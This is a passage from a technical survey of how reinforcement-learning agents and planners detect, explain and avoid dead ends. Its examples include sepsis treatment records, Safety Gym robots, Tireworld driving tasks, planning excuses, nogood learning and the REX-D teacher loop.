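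That is a modest gain, with the driver stranded on 14% of trips instead of the 17.5% that would result from a coin toss. Over ten trips, the chance of being stranded at least once is still 77%. An action that is certain to lead to a dead end gets a cap of 0, so the agent stops trying it, but it still takes other risky actions, only less often. The condition can also be impossible to meet. If the only two actions each carry an 80% risk, each can be chosen with a probability of at most 0.2, but the two probabilities must add up to 1 because the agent has to choose one of them.

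The agent also has to fail before it can learn about danger. All values of q start at 0, which the patent application calls a "presumption of innocence". After a failure, the −1 first affects the value of the last move, then spreads back to earlier moves over later attempts. This suits simulations, where the agent can easily make many attempts.

The method helps most when dead ends are common and rewards are far away, which Fatemi and colleagues call the bridge effect. If half the actions at each step lead off a bridge, an agent that moves at random has about one chance in 34 million of staying on it for 25 steps. In the patent application's bridge game, any step off the direct path starts a fall of random length. Standard exploration methods could need millions of attempts to learn to cross bridges of length 11 to 15. With the cap, the agent learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer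 than 3,000 attempts.

### Dead ends in intensive care

A hospital can't let a program try out treatments on patients, so Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, worked only with existing records. They looked for treatments to avoid and for medical dead ends, conditions in which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. They didn't try to find the best treatment, because that would require knowing how untried alternatives would have turned out.

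Their method uses two value functions, Q_D for death, which is described above, and Q_R for recovery. Q_R uses a reward of +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, again without discounting. It gives the highest probability of recovery still achievable after a treatment, so it corresponds to P* from the previous section but is learned from data instead of a model. Every stay in the records ends in recovery or death, so with perfect estimates Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D and one function would be enough. In practice, the two separately trained neural networks make different errors, and the method raises a flag only when both indicate danger.

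The paper's main theorem has three parts, each with a version for death and one for recovery:

- Q_D is −1 exactly when a treatment is certain to lead to death or a dead end. Q_R is 1 exactly when it is certain to lead to recovery or to a "rescue" state, from which the right treatments make recovery certain.
- Some threshold δ_D between −1 and 0 separates the treatments that are certain to lead to death or a dead end from all others. A similar threshold δ_R exists for recovery.
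- Choosing a treatment with probability at most 1 + Q_D meets the security condition. Choosing it with probability at least Q_R ensures that promising treatments are chosen often enough.

The theorem doesn't show where to put the thresholds. Its proof takes the most dangerous treatment that still leaves some chance of recovery and sets δ_D below that treatment's value, which may put the threshold very close to −1. The lower limit on the probability of choosing a promising treatment can't always hold, because two treatments that are both certain to lead to recovery would each have to be chosen with probability 1. The method uses Q_R only as a check on Q_D.

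Fatemi and colleagues first tested the theory on Life-Gate, a small grid world where the agent has to reach a "life gate". In one region, the agent can only drift towards a "death gate", which it reaches after a random number of steps. When the value functions were a little over 90% trained, thresholds of −0.7 for death and 0.7 for recovery separated this region from the rest of the grid, with a few errors.

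The hospital data covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The records held 44 measurements, grouped into four-hour steps. Each of the 25 possible treatments combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state, and two others estimated Q_D and Q_R. Because deaths were rare, every training batch of 64 steps included two final steps from patients who had died.

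The method judges a patient's state by the median value over all 25 treatments. The highest value would be less reliable, since it may belong to a treatment that doctors rarely gave in such a state. A red flag requires a median Q_D of −0.25 or lower and a median Q_R of 0.75 or lower. For a yellow flag, the thresholds are −0.15 and 0.85. A red flag can therefore mean an estimated 25% risk of death, which is far from a strict dead end, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends.

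The test set contained 2,942 of the 19,611 patients, all kept out of training, and 282 of them died. The method identified more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death as harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Up to 48 hours before death, it identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If these two rates apply to the whole test set, the method would have flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived, so nearly two in five of these early flags would be wrong. Lasting flags were more reliable, with a red flag persisting for more than eight hours in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of the survivors.

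Survivors and non-survivors had similar values before their first flag, but the values diverged afterwards. The treatments they received also had lower estimated values than the best fifth of the 25 options. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that better treatments were available, but the records alone can't establish this. If doctors give the highest doses to patients who look worst in ways the records omit, those doses will look dangerous. The records also count a stay as a death when the patient asks to stop treatment or staff disconnect life support. A condition in which doctors usually stop treatment can therefore look like a dead end even if further treatment might have helped.

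### Earlier warnings

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presents a method meant to detect dead ends earlier. Its networks estimate the distribution of outcomes for each treatment, and the treatment is judged by the average of the worst fraction α of that distribution. A training penalty keeps the networks from overrating treatments missing from the data.

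On 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer database, the method raised warnings about 10 hours earlier on average. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Either of the two changes alone gave an AUC of 0.77.

Judging by the worst outcomes gives the designer earlier warnings, but the designer can no longer tell a moderate risk from a hopeless state. In this problem the outcome is either −1 or 0. If α is 0.1 and a treatment carries a 10% risk of death, the worst tenth of outcomes is all deaths, so with perfect estimates the treatment would get −1, the same value as a dead end. The warnings also came earlier for patients who survived.

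*Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* applies the idea outside medicine, to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The method discourages each token in proportion to the probability that the finished text will be toxic, so it can avoid a word that is harmless in itself but tends to lead to toxic text.

### Whose policy decides what is lost

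In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. It succeeded in 51.6% of 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks. To estimate the chance of success at different points in an attempt, they restored saved simulator states and let the robot continue several times from each. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested state after which this estimate stayed at 10% or less.

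This estimate depends only on how the robot's own policy performs from a given state. In some failed attempts, the gripper hovered near the handle of a coffee pot without moving it. A better controller could presumably have picked up the pot from there.

Such a judgement can be self-fulfilling when an agent is still learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, describe a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times, decides that they are dangerous, and never practises on them again. They find the same flaw in Recovery RL, an earlier method that trains one policy for the task and a recovery policy for getting out of danger. A "safety critic" estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes, and the recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high. But these estimates are based on the task policy choosing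 all later actions. Early in training this policy performs poorly, so the critic rates many recoverable states as unrecoverable. Zhang and colleagues point out on a poster about their work that the agent can't correct this bias without violating safety.

Zhang and colleagues' method, DEA-RRL, trains the critic on the assumption that the recovery policy will act next, so a state counts as a dead end only if even the safest known behaviour leads to failure. To derive the threshold for blocking actions, they assume that transitions are deterministic and that failure always follows within H steps of entering a dead end. Failure carries a penalty of 1, and the discount factor is γ.

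1. From a dead end, failure comes after at most H steps, so the expected cost is at least γ^(H−1).
2. From any other state that is not already a failure, the best recovery policy can avoid failure forever, so the cost is 0.
3. An action that leads into a dead end adds one more step of discounting, so its cost is at least γ^H.

If the agent starts in a safe state and the recovery policy replaces every action whose estimated cost is γ^H or more, the agent never enters a dead end. With γ = 0.95 and H = 10, the threshold is 0.60. With H = 100, it falls to 0.006, so a tiny error in the critic could put an action that leads to a dead end below the threshold.

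The guarantee doesn't cover chance events. In Triangle Tireworld, suppose a puncture without a spare counts as a failure ten steps later. The short road then has a cost of 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21, well below the threshold, so the agent may take it. In practice, Zhang and colleagues set a lower threshold to allow for chance and estimation errors. "Dead end" also has a narrower meaning here. A robot stuck in a corner violates no safety rule, so the critic classifies it as safe even though it can't reach its goal.

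The method was tested in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach a target without entering hazardous areas. Any violation ended the attempt. The table gives the average reward after training, followed by the number of violations during training.

| Task | No safety method | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 / 1,642 | 2.8 / 311 | 2.9 / 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 / 3,330 | 7.5 / 92 | 20.8 / 86 |
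| PointGoal1 | 12.6 / 12,375 | 1.2 / 408 | 14.1 / 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 / 14,850 | 1.8 / 1,006 | 15.4 / 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 / 31,450 | 7.0 / 546 | 7.0 / 706 |

In three of the five tasks, DEA-RRL earned far more reward than Recovery RL and had fewer violations. In DoggoGoal1, the hardest to explore, it earned no more than Recovery RL and had more violations during training. Zhang and colleagues also added each safety system to a policy already trained without one, a test that shows more directly how many of the interventions were unnecessary. In StaticEnv, neither combination had a violation in 500 attempts, but Recovery RL intervened in 42% of steps and DEA-RRL in 1%.

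These counts leave out the failures in the data that the critic learned from beforehand. Half of the two million steps in that data came from training an agent with no safety method, and the other half came from random actions. The agent had fewer accidents during its own training partly because the critic had already learned from other agents' accidents.

A recovery policy may also be unreliable. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that on Ant, a simulated walking task, its recovery policy completed only 70% to 91% of recoveries, compared with 97% to 100% on two other tasks. A version of Recovery RL failed to learn on Ant. Its agent kept returning to unsafe states because it relied on recoveries that often failed, and it never learned to avoid those states unaided. *SafeExplorer* learned the task in all ten runs, with about a tenth as many falls as any other method that used recovery.

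### False alarms, misses and missing failures

A learned detector can miss dead ends or raise false alarms, and false alarms are harder to notice. If it wrongly gives an action the value −1, the cap is 0 and the agent never tries the action again, so it gets no evidence of the mistake. Judging actions by a recovery policy removes one source of false alarms. Where a simulator is available, designers can also restore flagged states and test whether the agent can recover from them.

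Another option is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then more failures go undetected. Rogers and colleagues measured this trade-off with a simple predictor trained on the robot controller's internal activity. They counted an alarm as useful only if it came before the point of no return.

| Predicted failure probability needed for an alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failed attempts with a useful alarm | Median warning time |
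|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At the robot's overall success rate, the lowest threshold would give about 43 useful alarms and 33 false ones per 100 attempts, and the highest would give about 16 useful and 7 false. The lowest threshold may be worth using if an alarm only pauses the robot for a quick check, but it would eliminate almost two thirds of the robot's successes if each alarm ends the attempt.

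Missed dead ends are easier to notice because they lead to repeated failures from states that the detector rated as safe. An agent that can make more attempts corrects these errors by learning from each failure. Fixed records provide no new failures, and neural networks tend to overestimate values, which makes misses more likely. The training penalty that Killian and colleagues used counteracts this, as does including extra fatal steps in each training batch.

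Neither remedy works if the records contain no failures. No −1 enters the calculation, so q = 0 for every action fits the data perfectly, and the detector rates every action as safe. Records that do contain failures may still cover too few kinds. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the failures from their agent's ordinary training resembled one another, so they added the random actions for variety. Taking random actions is easy in a simulator but unacceptable with patients or an expensive robot.

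An agent can instead treat unfamiliarity as a warning. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either follows this policy or does nothing, and it becomes more cautious when its inputs look unfamiliar. It needs no teacher or examples of irreparable errors, but doing nothing has to be safe, which it isn't for a car in the middle of a motorway, for example.

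*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates how reversible each action is in each state and, after a risky step, returns the agent to an earlier saved state. Reversibility is an imperfect guide to dead ends, since some irreversible moves are harmless. The rollback also requires restoring a saved state, which is possible in a simulator but not, for example, with a real car that has a flat tyre.

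## Finding the action that led to the dead end

An agent that reaches a dead end can avoid repeating the failure only if it finds the cause. It has to work out both when the goal became unreachable and which facts about its current state prevent it from reaching the goal. It may not notice the failure until several steps after the action that caused it.

The following example simplifies a delivery task with limited fuel from *Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search* (Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2016). A truck at a depot has to take a parcel from a farm to a shop. One road connects the depot to the farm, and another connects the depot to the shop. Driving along either road uses one unit of fuel, and the truck has three units, exactly enough to fetch the parcel and deliver it. Suppose the truck goes to the shop first.

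| Action | Fuel left | Drives still needed | Can the truck still deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start at the depot) | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 1. Drive to the shop | 2 | 4 | No |
| 2. Drive to the depot | 1 | 3 | No |
| 3. Drive to the farm | 0 | 2 | No |
| 4. Load the parcel | 0 | 2 | No |
| 5. Try to drive to the depot | 0 | 2 | No |

The first drive caused the dead end, so the start is the last recoverable state, meaning the last state in this attempt from which the truck could still have reached its goal. A learner that has not yet learned that driving uses fuel detects no problem until the fifth action fails because the tank is empty. The drive to the farm used the last of the fuel, but every plan for this delivery includes that drive, so it would be a mistake to identify it as the cause of the dead end.

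Once its model includes fuel use, the agent can find the last recoverable state by running its planner on the recorded states. Every state that follows a dead end is also a dead end, so the agent doesn't have to test them all. It can test the middle state, keep the half of the record that must contain the change from recoverable to dead end, and repeat. For an attempt of 100 steps, this takes about seven planning runs.

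The action taken in the last recoverable state isn't always a mistake. A driver in Triangle Tireworld who is stranded by a puncture on the only road left had no better option at that point, but may have had one earlier. Knowing when the goal became unreachable also does little to help an agent in a new state. To recognise a similar danger there, it needs to know which facts led to the dead end.

### Excuses

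In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) proposed a way for a planner to explain why it has found no plan. They had worked with a household robot whose sensors often failed. If its camera missed an object on a table, the robot couldn't plan any task that required that object, and they wanted it to tell the user why.

An excuse explains why the agent cannot reach the goal. It is a changed version of the current state from which the agent could reach it. The change may add objects but not remove any. It must not alter facts that contribute directly to the goal, because otherwise the easiest excuse would always be a state in which the task is already done.

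In their example, a robot in a hall has to get to room 1. The doors to rooms 1 and 2 are locked, the key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. Many changes would help, so Göbelbecker and colleagues define three grades of excuse:

- An excuse is *acceptable* if no smaller part of the change would be enough. Moving both keys to the hall is not acceptable, because either key would do.
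- An acceptable excuse is *good* if no better excuse explains it. "Door 1 is unlocked" is not good, because the robot could unlock that door itself if the key were in the hall.
- A good excuse is *perfect* if no other good excuse costs less, given a cost for each kind of change.

Sometimes two excuses explain each other, and both count as good under the definition. For example, if the robot had the key to room 2, it could unlock the door to that room, and if the door were unlocked, it could eventually get the key.

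An ordinary planner can find excuses if the designer adds artificial actions that each change one fact. Every real action switches on a flag called "started", which disables the artificial actions, so a plan can use them only at the beginning. They have such high costs that a planner that minimizes total cost uses as few of them as possible. The changes they make are the excuse, and the rest of the plan shows how the agent would then reach the goal.

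An excuse found this way is always acceptable, but it may not be good. If it changes something that the agent's own actions could have changed, the program takes the conditions that the plan relied on as a new goal and searches for another excuse. It repeats this until it finds no further excuse or returns to an earlier one.

Finding excuses is as hard as planning if the number of added objects is limited, and no algorithm can solve every case if the number is unlimited. In a test with 12 rooms connected in a ring, a planner that guarantees the lowest cost took almost 20 minutes to find an excuse with one change. A faster planner took 73 seconds, but its excuse had twice the cost. A learner that used such an excuse to assign blame could blame harmless facts.

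The waypoint method from the section on computing dead ends locates the obstacle on the way to the goal. In a planetary rover task in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, the obstacle was the sixth waypoint. The method doesn't identify an earlier action that created the obstacle. It also needs a lot of memory for long plans. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* reports that a few problems took more than 500 megabytes.

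### From an excuse to a dangerous rule

Martínez Martínez's thesis uses excuses to find out which actions to be careful with:

1. The agent reaches a dead end. (In the 2014 version of the method, the teacher confirms this.)
2. The agent computes an excuse, which gives a changed state s_φ.
3. It compares s_φ with its actual state s. The difference, s △ s_φ, contains the dangerous literals.
4. It adds each new dangerous literal to a library, with an acceptable risk of 0.
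5. It marks a rule as dangerous if any of the rule's possible outcomes includes a literal from the library. It does this again whenever it updates its rules.

If a car has a flat tyre and there is no spare in the car or at its location, the excuse might be "the tyre is not flat". The literal "flat" is in the actual state but not in the state changed by the excuse, so the agent stores "flat" with an acceptable risk of 0. It then marks the rule "move", because moving can cause a flat tyre. It leaves the rules for loading a spare and changing a tyre unmarked because those actions cannot cause one.

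In the 2014 paper, Martínez and colleagues stored an acceptable risk for each rule instead of each literal. *Safe robot execution in model-based reinforcement learning* (Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, 2015) then described the causes of dead ends as dangerous action effects. Storing literals suits a learner that keeps revising its rules. If the learner replaces one driving rule with two, the entry for "flat" remains valid and it can mark both new rules.

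The mark covers every drive, though many are not dangerous, such as drives to places with plenty of spares. The car can't reach any goal without driving, so an agent that never used a marked rule would stay where it is. The mark therefore only prompts a safety check before the action.

### Which excuse does the agent find?

The flat tyre has other excuses. The car could drive on if it carried a spare, or if there were one at its location. Suppose the car is one move from the goal and the learner already knows how to load a spare and change a tyre. The table gives the value of each resulting plan, with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.95.

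| Excuse | Plan it allows | Value | Fact it blames | Rule that can cause this fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tyre is not flat | Drive | 0.95 | The tyre is flat | Move |
| The car carries a spare | Change the tyre, drive | 0.90 | No spare in the car | Change the tyre |
| There is a spare here | Load it, change the tyre, drive | 0.86 | No spare here | Load a spare |

Each excuse changes a single fact, so all three are acceptable, but only the first leads to the rule "move". Changing a tyre uses up the spare in the car, and loading a spare removes it from its place, so with either of the other excuses the agent would mark one of these two actions. Both actions can rescue the agent, and marking them would give it no new reason to avoid the short road. If the agent's states list only positive facts, the third excuse is no more useful, because the difference is then "there is a spare here",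 which no rule can bring about, and the agent marks nothing.

The third excuse best fits the definition of a good excuse. If there were a spare here, the driver could load it and change the tyre, so this excuse explains the other two. Neither of them explains it, because no action makes a spare appear at the roadside. The 2014 paper requires excuses that other excuses don't explain. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out "the tyre is not flat", and the diagnosis would fail.

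Martínez Martínez also defines good excuses this way but describes a more practical way to select them. A filter keeps changes that no known action could bring about, as well as facts that depend on one another in a circle. All three excuses can pass it because they form such a circle: driving requires an intact tyre, getting to another place to load a spare requires driving, and changing a tyre requires a loaded spare. The planner then tries the remaining candidates, and the agent selects those that give the best results. If "best" means the highest value, the agent selects "the tyre is not flat" because it needs the shortest plan. If only the probability of success counts, all three tie, and the thesis gives no further rule for choosing between them. Martínez Martínez also warns that some excuses may open invalid paths to the goal.

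A learner that hasn't yet discovered how to change a tyre is less likely to make a mistake here. In its model a spare is of no use, so "the tyre is not flat" is the only one of the three that works. The learner then stores "flat" in the library, and because none of the library updates in the thesis removes a literal, the entry stays there after the learner finds out about spares. This doesn't help a learner that discovers tyre changes before its first dead end.

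Comparing the dead end with the last recoverable state could help to settle the choice. Between the two, the car's position changed and its tyre went flat. The car already had no spare before the move, and its destination never had one. An agent that considered only the facts changed by its last move would have to blame the flat tyre, because an excuse may not change the car's position when the goal is a position.

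The diagnosis is more reliable when no action can repair the damage. In Exploding Blocksworld, nothing restores a destroyed block, so no other excuse can explain "the block is not destroyed". The agent correctly marks the rule for putting down blocks.

An excuse such as "There is a spare here" would be useful to someone who wants to help, though it explains poorly what went wrong. In *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks* (2023), when a robot lacks a step in a task, a person demonstrates only how to reach the state the excuse describes, and the robot does the rest. In experiments and a pilot user study, this cut demonstration time by 61% compared with demonstrating the whole task.

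### Remembering the situation

A flat tyre is a dead end only when no spare is available, but a library of single literals can't express this. The agent in Ng and Petrick's *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems* keeps more of the context, using a "failure buffer" to store the state and action that led to a dead end. It doesn't choose that action in that state again. The agent needs to know when each action is possible, but not what its effects are.

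An entry for one exact state would rarely be useful, so the agent replaces the names of objects with variables. After a fatal puncture, the important part of an entry might be:

```
move(?X, ?Y)   when   ¬spare-in-car ∧ ¬spare-at(?X) ∧ ¬spare-at(?Y)
```

This entry covers every road between two places without spares when the car carries none, on any map. It is still a little too narrow because it requires that ?X have no spare, which makes no difference once the car has left without one. The entry doesn't match a car that leaves a spare behind at ?X, so the agent may have to get stranded again to learn about that case. When two entries for the same action differ in only one literal, the agent can merge them by dropping that literal.

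Sometimes avoiding the last action is not enough, because the agent had no alternative by then. Ng and Petrick describe two trips that show how their agent traces the problem further back. On the first, the car makes two moves along the short route and has a fatal puncture at the end of the second. The agent stores that second move in its buffer. On the next trip it makes the same first move, but the buffer rules out the second, so it takes a side road. It has a puncture there, loads a spare, changes the tyre and drives on along the only road. Then it has another puncture and has no spare.

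The agent works backwards through this trip. It had only one possible action when it made the last move, when it changed the tyre and when it loaded the spare. At the turn onto the side road, the buffer had already ruled out the other road. The agent had a real choice only at the start, so it stores the first move of the trip.

This procedure finds the last apparent choice, not the last recoverable state. The car could still have reached the goal from the side road if it had been luckier with its tyres. The alternative at the start may also be dangerous, and the agent would have to fail more times to discover this.

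In a Tireworld problem with 2⁵⁹ possible states, the version with both variables and backward tracing learned the best policy within a few episodes. When the agent started with entries from a smaller map, it learned this policy almost immediately. In a second domain, where a robot had to inspect objects without running out of energy, transferred entries reduced the number of dead ends but did not increase the reward.

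Ng and Petrick prove that their agent never wrongly concludes that an action can lead to a dead end, provided objects of the same type are interchangeable unless the action names them. The proof doesn't cover a world where a rescue vehicle parked at one place could reach ?Y but one parked elsewhere could not. The entry records only that some other place has a rescue vehicle, so the agent could confuse a safe move with one that can lead to a dead end.

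Even when this condition holds, the agent treats an action with a 1% risk of a dead end the same as one with a 100% risk. Ng and Petrick assume that some policy is certain to avoid dead ends. If every road carried some risk, the buffer could eventually rule them all out.

A negative reward for dead ends can generalize even worse. Ng and Petrick tried this in the inspection task, where the robot could run low on energy only after moving. If it reached dead ends more often than goals while exploring, it learned to avoid moving altogether. Where it could, it stayed in one place, for example by docking and undocking repeatedly. The learner estimated the values of moves from shared features, so the penalty for a few fatal moves lowered its estimates for all moves.

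### Learning nogoods while planning

With a known model, a planner can learn from dead ends during its search, before the agent acts. It learns combinations of facts that make the goal unreachable, often called nogoods. Steinmetz and Hoffmann introduced such a method in 2016 for classical planning, where every action has one known outcome.

In their original delivery example, the truck has only two units of fuel, which is too little to take one parcel from the farm to the shop and another from the shop to the farm. Suppose the search first tries driving to the farm, which leaves one unit. The truck can then load the parcel and return to the depot, but this empties the tank. After trying everything that could follow the drive to the farm, the search identifies the state there as a dead end and looks for the reason.

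The planner has a quick test for dead ends, which checks whether the truck could achieve various subgoals. At first, each subgoal is a single fact. From the farm, the truck can get to the depot, and it already has one unit of fuel, so both facts pass the test. But it can't be at the depot and still have one unit of fuel, because the drive uses it up. The planner adds this combination as a new subgoal. The test now classifies the state at the farm as a dead end, as well as the state where the truck has driven to the shop first, so the planner can skip that branch.

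The planner also stores a simpler and much faster test. A state is a dead end if the truck is at the farm with less than two units of fuel and the first parcel isn't at the shop. The planner leaves out the second parcel's position because it doesn't matter.

On problems that the planner solved both with and without this kind of learning, learning reduced the number of states searched by a geometric mean factor of 412 in the NoMystery domain and 681 in Rovers. The experiments used tasks with tight resource limits, where dead ends are common. On several other benchmarks, learning often took more time than it saved.

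A later method by Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Search and Learn*, stores partial descriptions of states that the agent can't escape from. Applied to the stranded car, it would work like this:

1. Start with one fact that conflicts with the goal: the car is at stop A. This isn't enough, because a car at stop A might be able to drive away.
2. Add that the tyre is flat. The car might still carry a spare.
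3. Add that there is no spare in the car. There might still be one at stop A.
4. Add that there is no spare at stop A. Now no action leads out, so these four facts form a nogood.

The planner can ignore all the other roads and spares on the map. Unlike a library that contains only "flat", this nogood describes the actual dead end. However, it names stop A, so it would not apply to another stop. Ng and Petrick's entries are more general in this respect because they contain variables.

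Like the rules SixthSense learns, nogoods from either method are reliable only if the model is correct, so a learner would have to check or discard them each time it learned a new action. Entries in Ng and Petrick's buffer come instead from failures that actually happened.

### Dead ends as training data

Neural planners can also learn to avoid dead ends from examples, but how well they learn depends on how they use failed attempts. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) trains a network partly by relabelling failures. If an attempt misses its goal, the program treats something the attempt did achieve as the goal, and the attempt becomes an example of success. This gives the network more examples to learn from, but the relabelled examples no longer show that an attempt reached a dead end.

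One of the test domains, Childsnack, involves making sandwiches for children, some of whom need gluten-free food. An agent that runs out of gluten-free ingredients too early can't feed everyone. But it has fed some of the children, so the program relabels the attempt as a success at feeding those children. The network gets no examples of how to avoid the dead end for the original goal. The best version of the network solved 82.4% of the test problems across all domains, but the paper reports difficulty learning a general policy for Childsnack.

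*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) keeps dead ends as separate training examples alongside successful attempts. A network trained this way can learn to steer a search away from dead ends, but a label on the final state doesn't identify which action made the goal unreachable.

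## Avoiding dangerous actions and asking a teacher

After its first fatal puncture in Triangle Tireworld, the learner has "flat" in its library of dangerous literals and a mark on its rule for driving. It still has to drive, so it must decide which drives to risk. Martínez Martínez describes an extension of REX-D for making this decision. Before the learner takes a marked action, it predicts the possible results. If the risk is too high, it looks for another plan, and if it finds none, it asks a teacher.

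### The REX-D loop

REX-D explores by executing the action it has tried least, until its experience of each action reaches an exploration threshold. It then plans, and if it finds no plan, it asks the teacher for a demonstration. The teacher names the action and the objects involved, then performs the action.

The agent starts with no actions, so it first asks the teacher for a demonstration. Martínez Martínez gives an example to show why demonstrations are so useful. Suppose a robot can open a box only when six true-or-false facts about it have the right values. In the worst case, the robot has to try the action in 2⁶ = 64 different situations before it succeeds once. The failures teach it little, because it can't tell which facts were wrong. If a demonstration provides the first success, the robot can then change the six facts one at a time and find out which of them matter in only six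 trials.

In Exploding Blocksworld, REX-D needed five to seven demonstrations, none of them after the fifth episode. REX, an earlier algorithm without a teacher, executed about 120 more exploratory actions on average. REX-D can reduce its requests further by revising doubtful preconditions itself and by finishing the parts of a task it already knows before it asks. When Martínez Martínez changed the goal of the assembly task to include an unfamiliar front plate, a robot that worked this way asked for one demonstration. Without this feature, it asked before placing anything, and the teacher had to place every part. However, asking less often is riskier where dead ends are common. In Exploding Blocksworld, the robot's own attempts sometimes ended in a dead end, while the demonstrations followed the best path.

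The basic loop does nothing to prevent dead ends. While exploring, the agent may repeat an action that has already stranded it. Once it starts planning, it asks the teacher for help only when it can't find a plan. A driver at the start of the short road has a plan that works 65% of the time, so it doesn't ask for help.

### Checking a marked action

The avoidance procedure changes both exploration and planning. Before exploring an action, the agent adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that contain a given dangerous literal. If the sum is above the acceptable risk for that literal, it doesn't explore the action. Acceptable risks start at 0, so a learner with "flat" in its library stops exploring drives, even to places with plenty of spares.

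The agent uses a finer test for actions that are part of a plan. Before it executes a marked action, it does the following:

1. It applies each possible outcome of the rule to the current state and runs the planner from the result.
2. If the planner finds no way to the goal, the agent adds the probability of that outcome to the expected risk of each dangerous literal the outcome contains.
3. If no literal's expected risk is above its acceptable risk, the agent executes the action.
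4. Otherwise, it plans again without the rule. If it finds a new plan, it checks that plan in the same way.
5. If it finds none, it tells the teacher which action it intends to take. The teacher either confirms that the action is safe or demonstrates a safer one.
6. After a confirmation, the agent raises the acceptable risk r of the literal to max(r, r′ + ε), where r′ is the expected risk it has just calculated and ε is a small margin. After a demonstration, it can use the new action in its plans.

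The first version of the method, which Martínez and colleagues published in 2014, was simpler and relied more on the teacher.

| | 2014 version | Thesis version |
|---|---|---|
| What has an acceptable risk | Each dangerous rule | Each dangerous literal |
| Exploring a dangerous rule | Never | Only within the acceptable risk |
| How the agent adds up risk | One total for all outcomes that lead to a dead end | A separate total for each dangerous literal |
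| What it does if the risk is too high | Asks the teacher at once | Looks for another plan, then asks |

Martínez and colleagues introduced the search for another plan in a 2015 paper at IROS, a robotics conference. With it, the agent doesn't need to ask the teacher whenever it already knows a safer way. Suppose the assembly robot has one rule for placing a peg that is lying flat and another for placing an upright one, and knows how to stand a peg up. If it first plans to place the flat peg directly, the 2014 version asks the teacher. The 2015 version removes the rule for placing flat pegs, plans to stand the peg up first, and continues without asking.

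The separate totals are more doubtful. Suppose placing a part loses a peg with probability 0.2 and cracks a plate with probability 0.2, and either accident makes the assembly impossible. The 2014 version compares the total of 0.4 with the acceptable risk. The later version compares the 0.2 for each accident with a separate limit for that accident. If a teacher has accepted a risk of 0.2 for each accident on different occasions, the robot will now take a total risk of 0.4 without asking.

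### A question about the short road

On the small driving map used earlier, stop A on the short road has no spare and stop B on the long road has one. The car is at the start with a good tyre, and the acceptable risk for "flat" is 0. The planner proposes driving to stop A, so the agent checks both outcomes:

| Predicted result | Probability | Can the planner reach the goal? | Added to the risk of "flat" |
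|---|---|---|---|
| At stop A with a good tyre | 0.65 | Yes | 0 |
| At stop A with a flat tyre | 0.35 | No | 0.35 |

The expected risk of 0.35 is above 0, so the agent looks for another plan. The procedure as written can't find one here, because the learner has a single driving rule for the whole map, and removing it also stops the car from using the long road. If the agent removed only the instance of the rule for the road to stop A, it would find the long road by itself. Instead, it asks the teacher, who sends it along the long road.

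Once the learner has learned how to change a tyre, it can take the long road without asking the teacher. The planner finds a way to continue from stop B even with a flat tyre, so neither outcome adds to the risk.

If the short road were the only one, the teacher would have to confirm the drive. The agent would then raise the acceptable risk for "flat" to just over 0.35 and stop asking about drives with that risk. Martínez Martínez includes this step for tasks in which nobody can avoid dead ends completely. The margin ε above the estimated risk has to be large enough to allow for changes in that estimate. After 7 punctures in 20 drives, the estimate is 0.35. One more puncture would raise it to 8/21, or about 0.38, and an agent with a margin of 0.01 would ask again.

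A confirmation can also come too early. Suppose the learner has had a fatal puncture but has never changed a tyre, and the teacher has just sent it to stop B. On a longer map, the next drive leads to another stop with a spare. The learner predicts that a puncture on this drive would be fatal too, because its model contains no way to repair a tyre. When it asks, the teacher can see the spare and confirms that the drive is safe. The learner then raises the acceptable risk for "flat" to just over 0.35 on every road.

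On its next trip, the learner can take the short road without asking the teacher. It will also favour that road, since a planner that knows about punctures but not about tyre changes picks the route with fewer stops. The teacher's answer was correct for that road, but the agent has recorded it as a general permission to risk flat tyres. The 2014 version has the same flaw, since its single driving rule also covers every road. In both versions, the agent never lowers an acceptable risk once it has raised it.

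The learner escapes this trap if it has a puncture beside a spare. It then has no plan, so it asks for help and sees the teacher load the spare and change the tyre. A more cautious design could store each confirmation with the situation it was given for, as Ng and Petrick store the situations that led to dead ends.

### Risks that add up along a route

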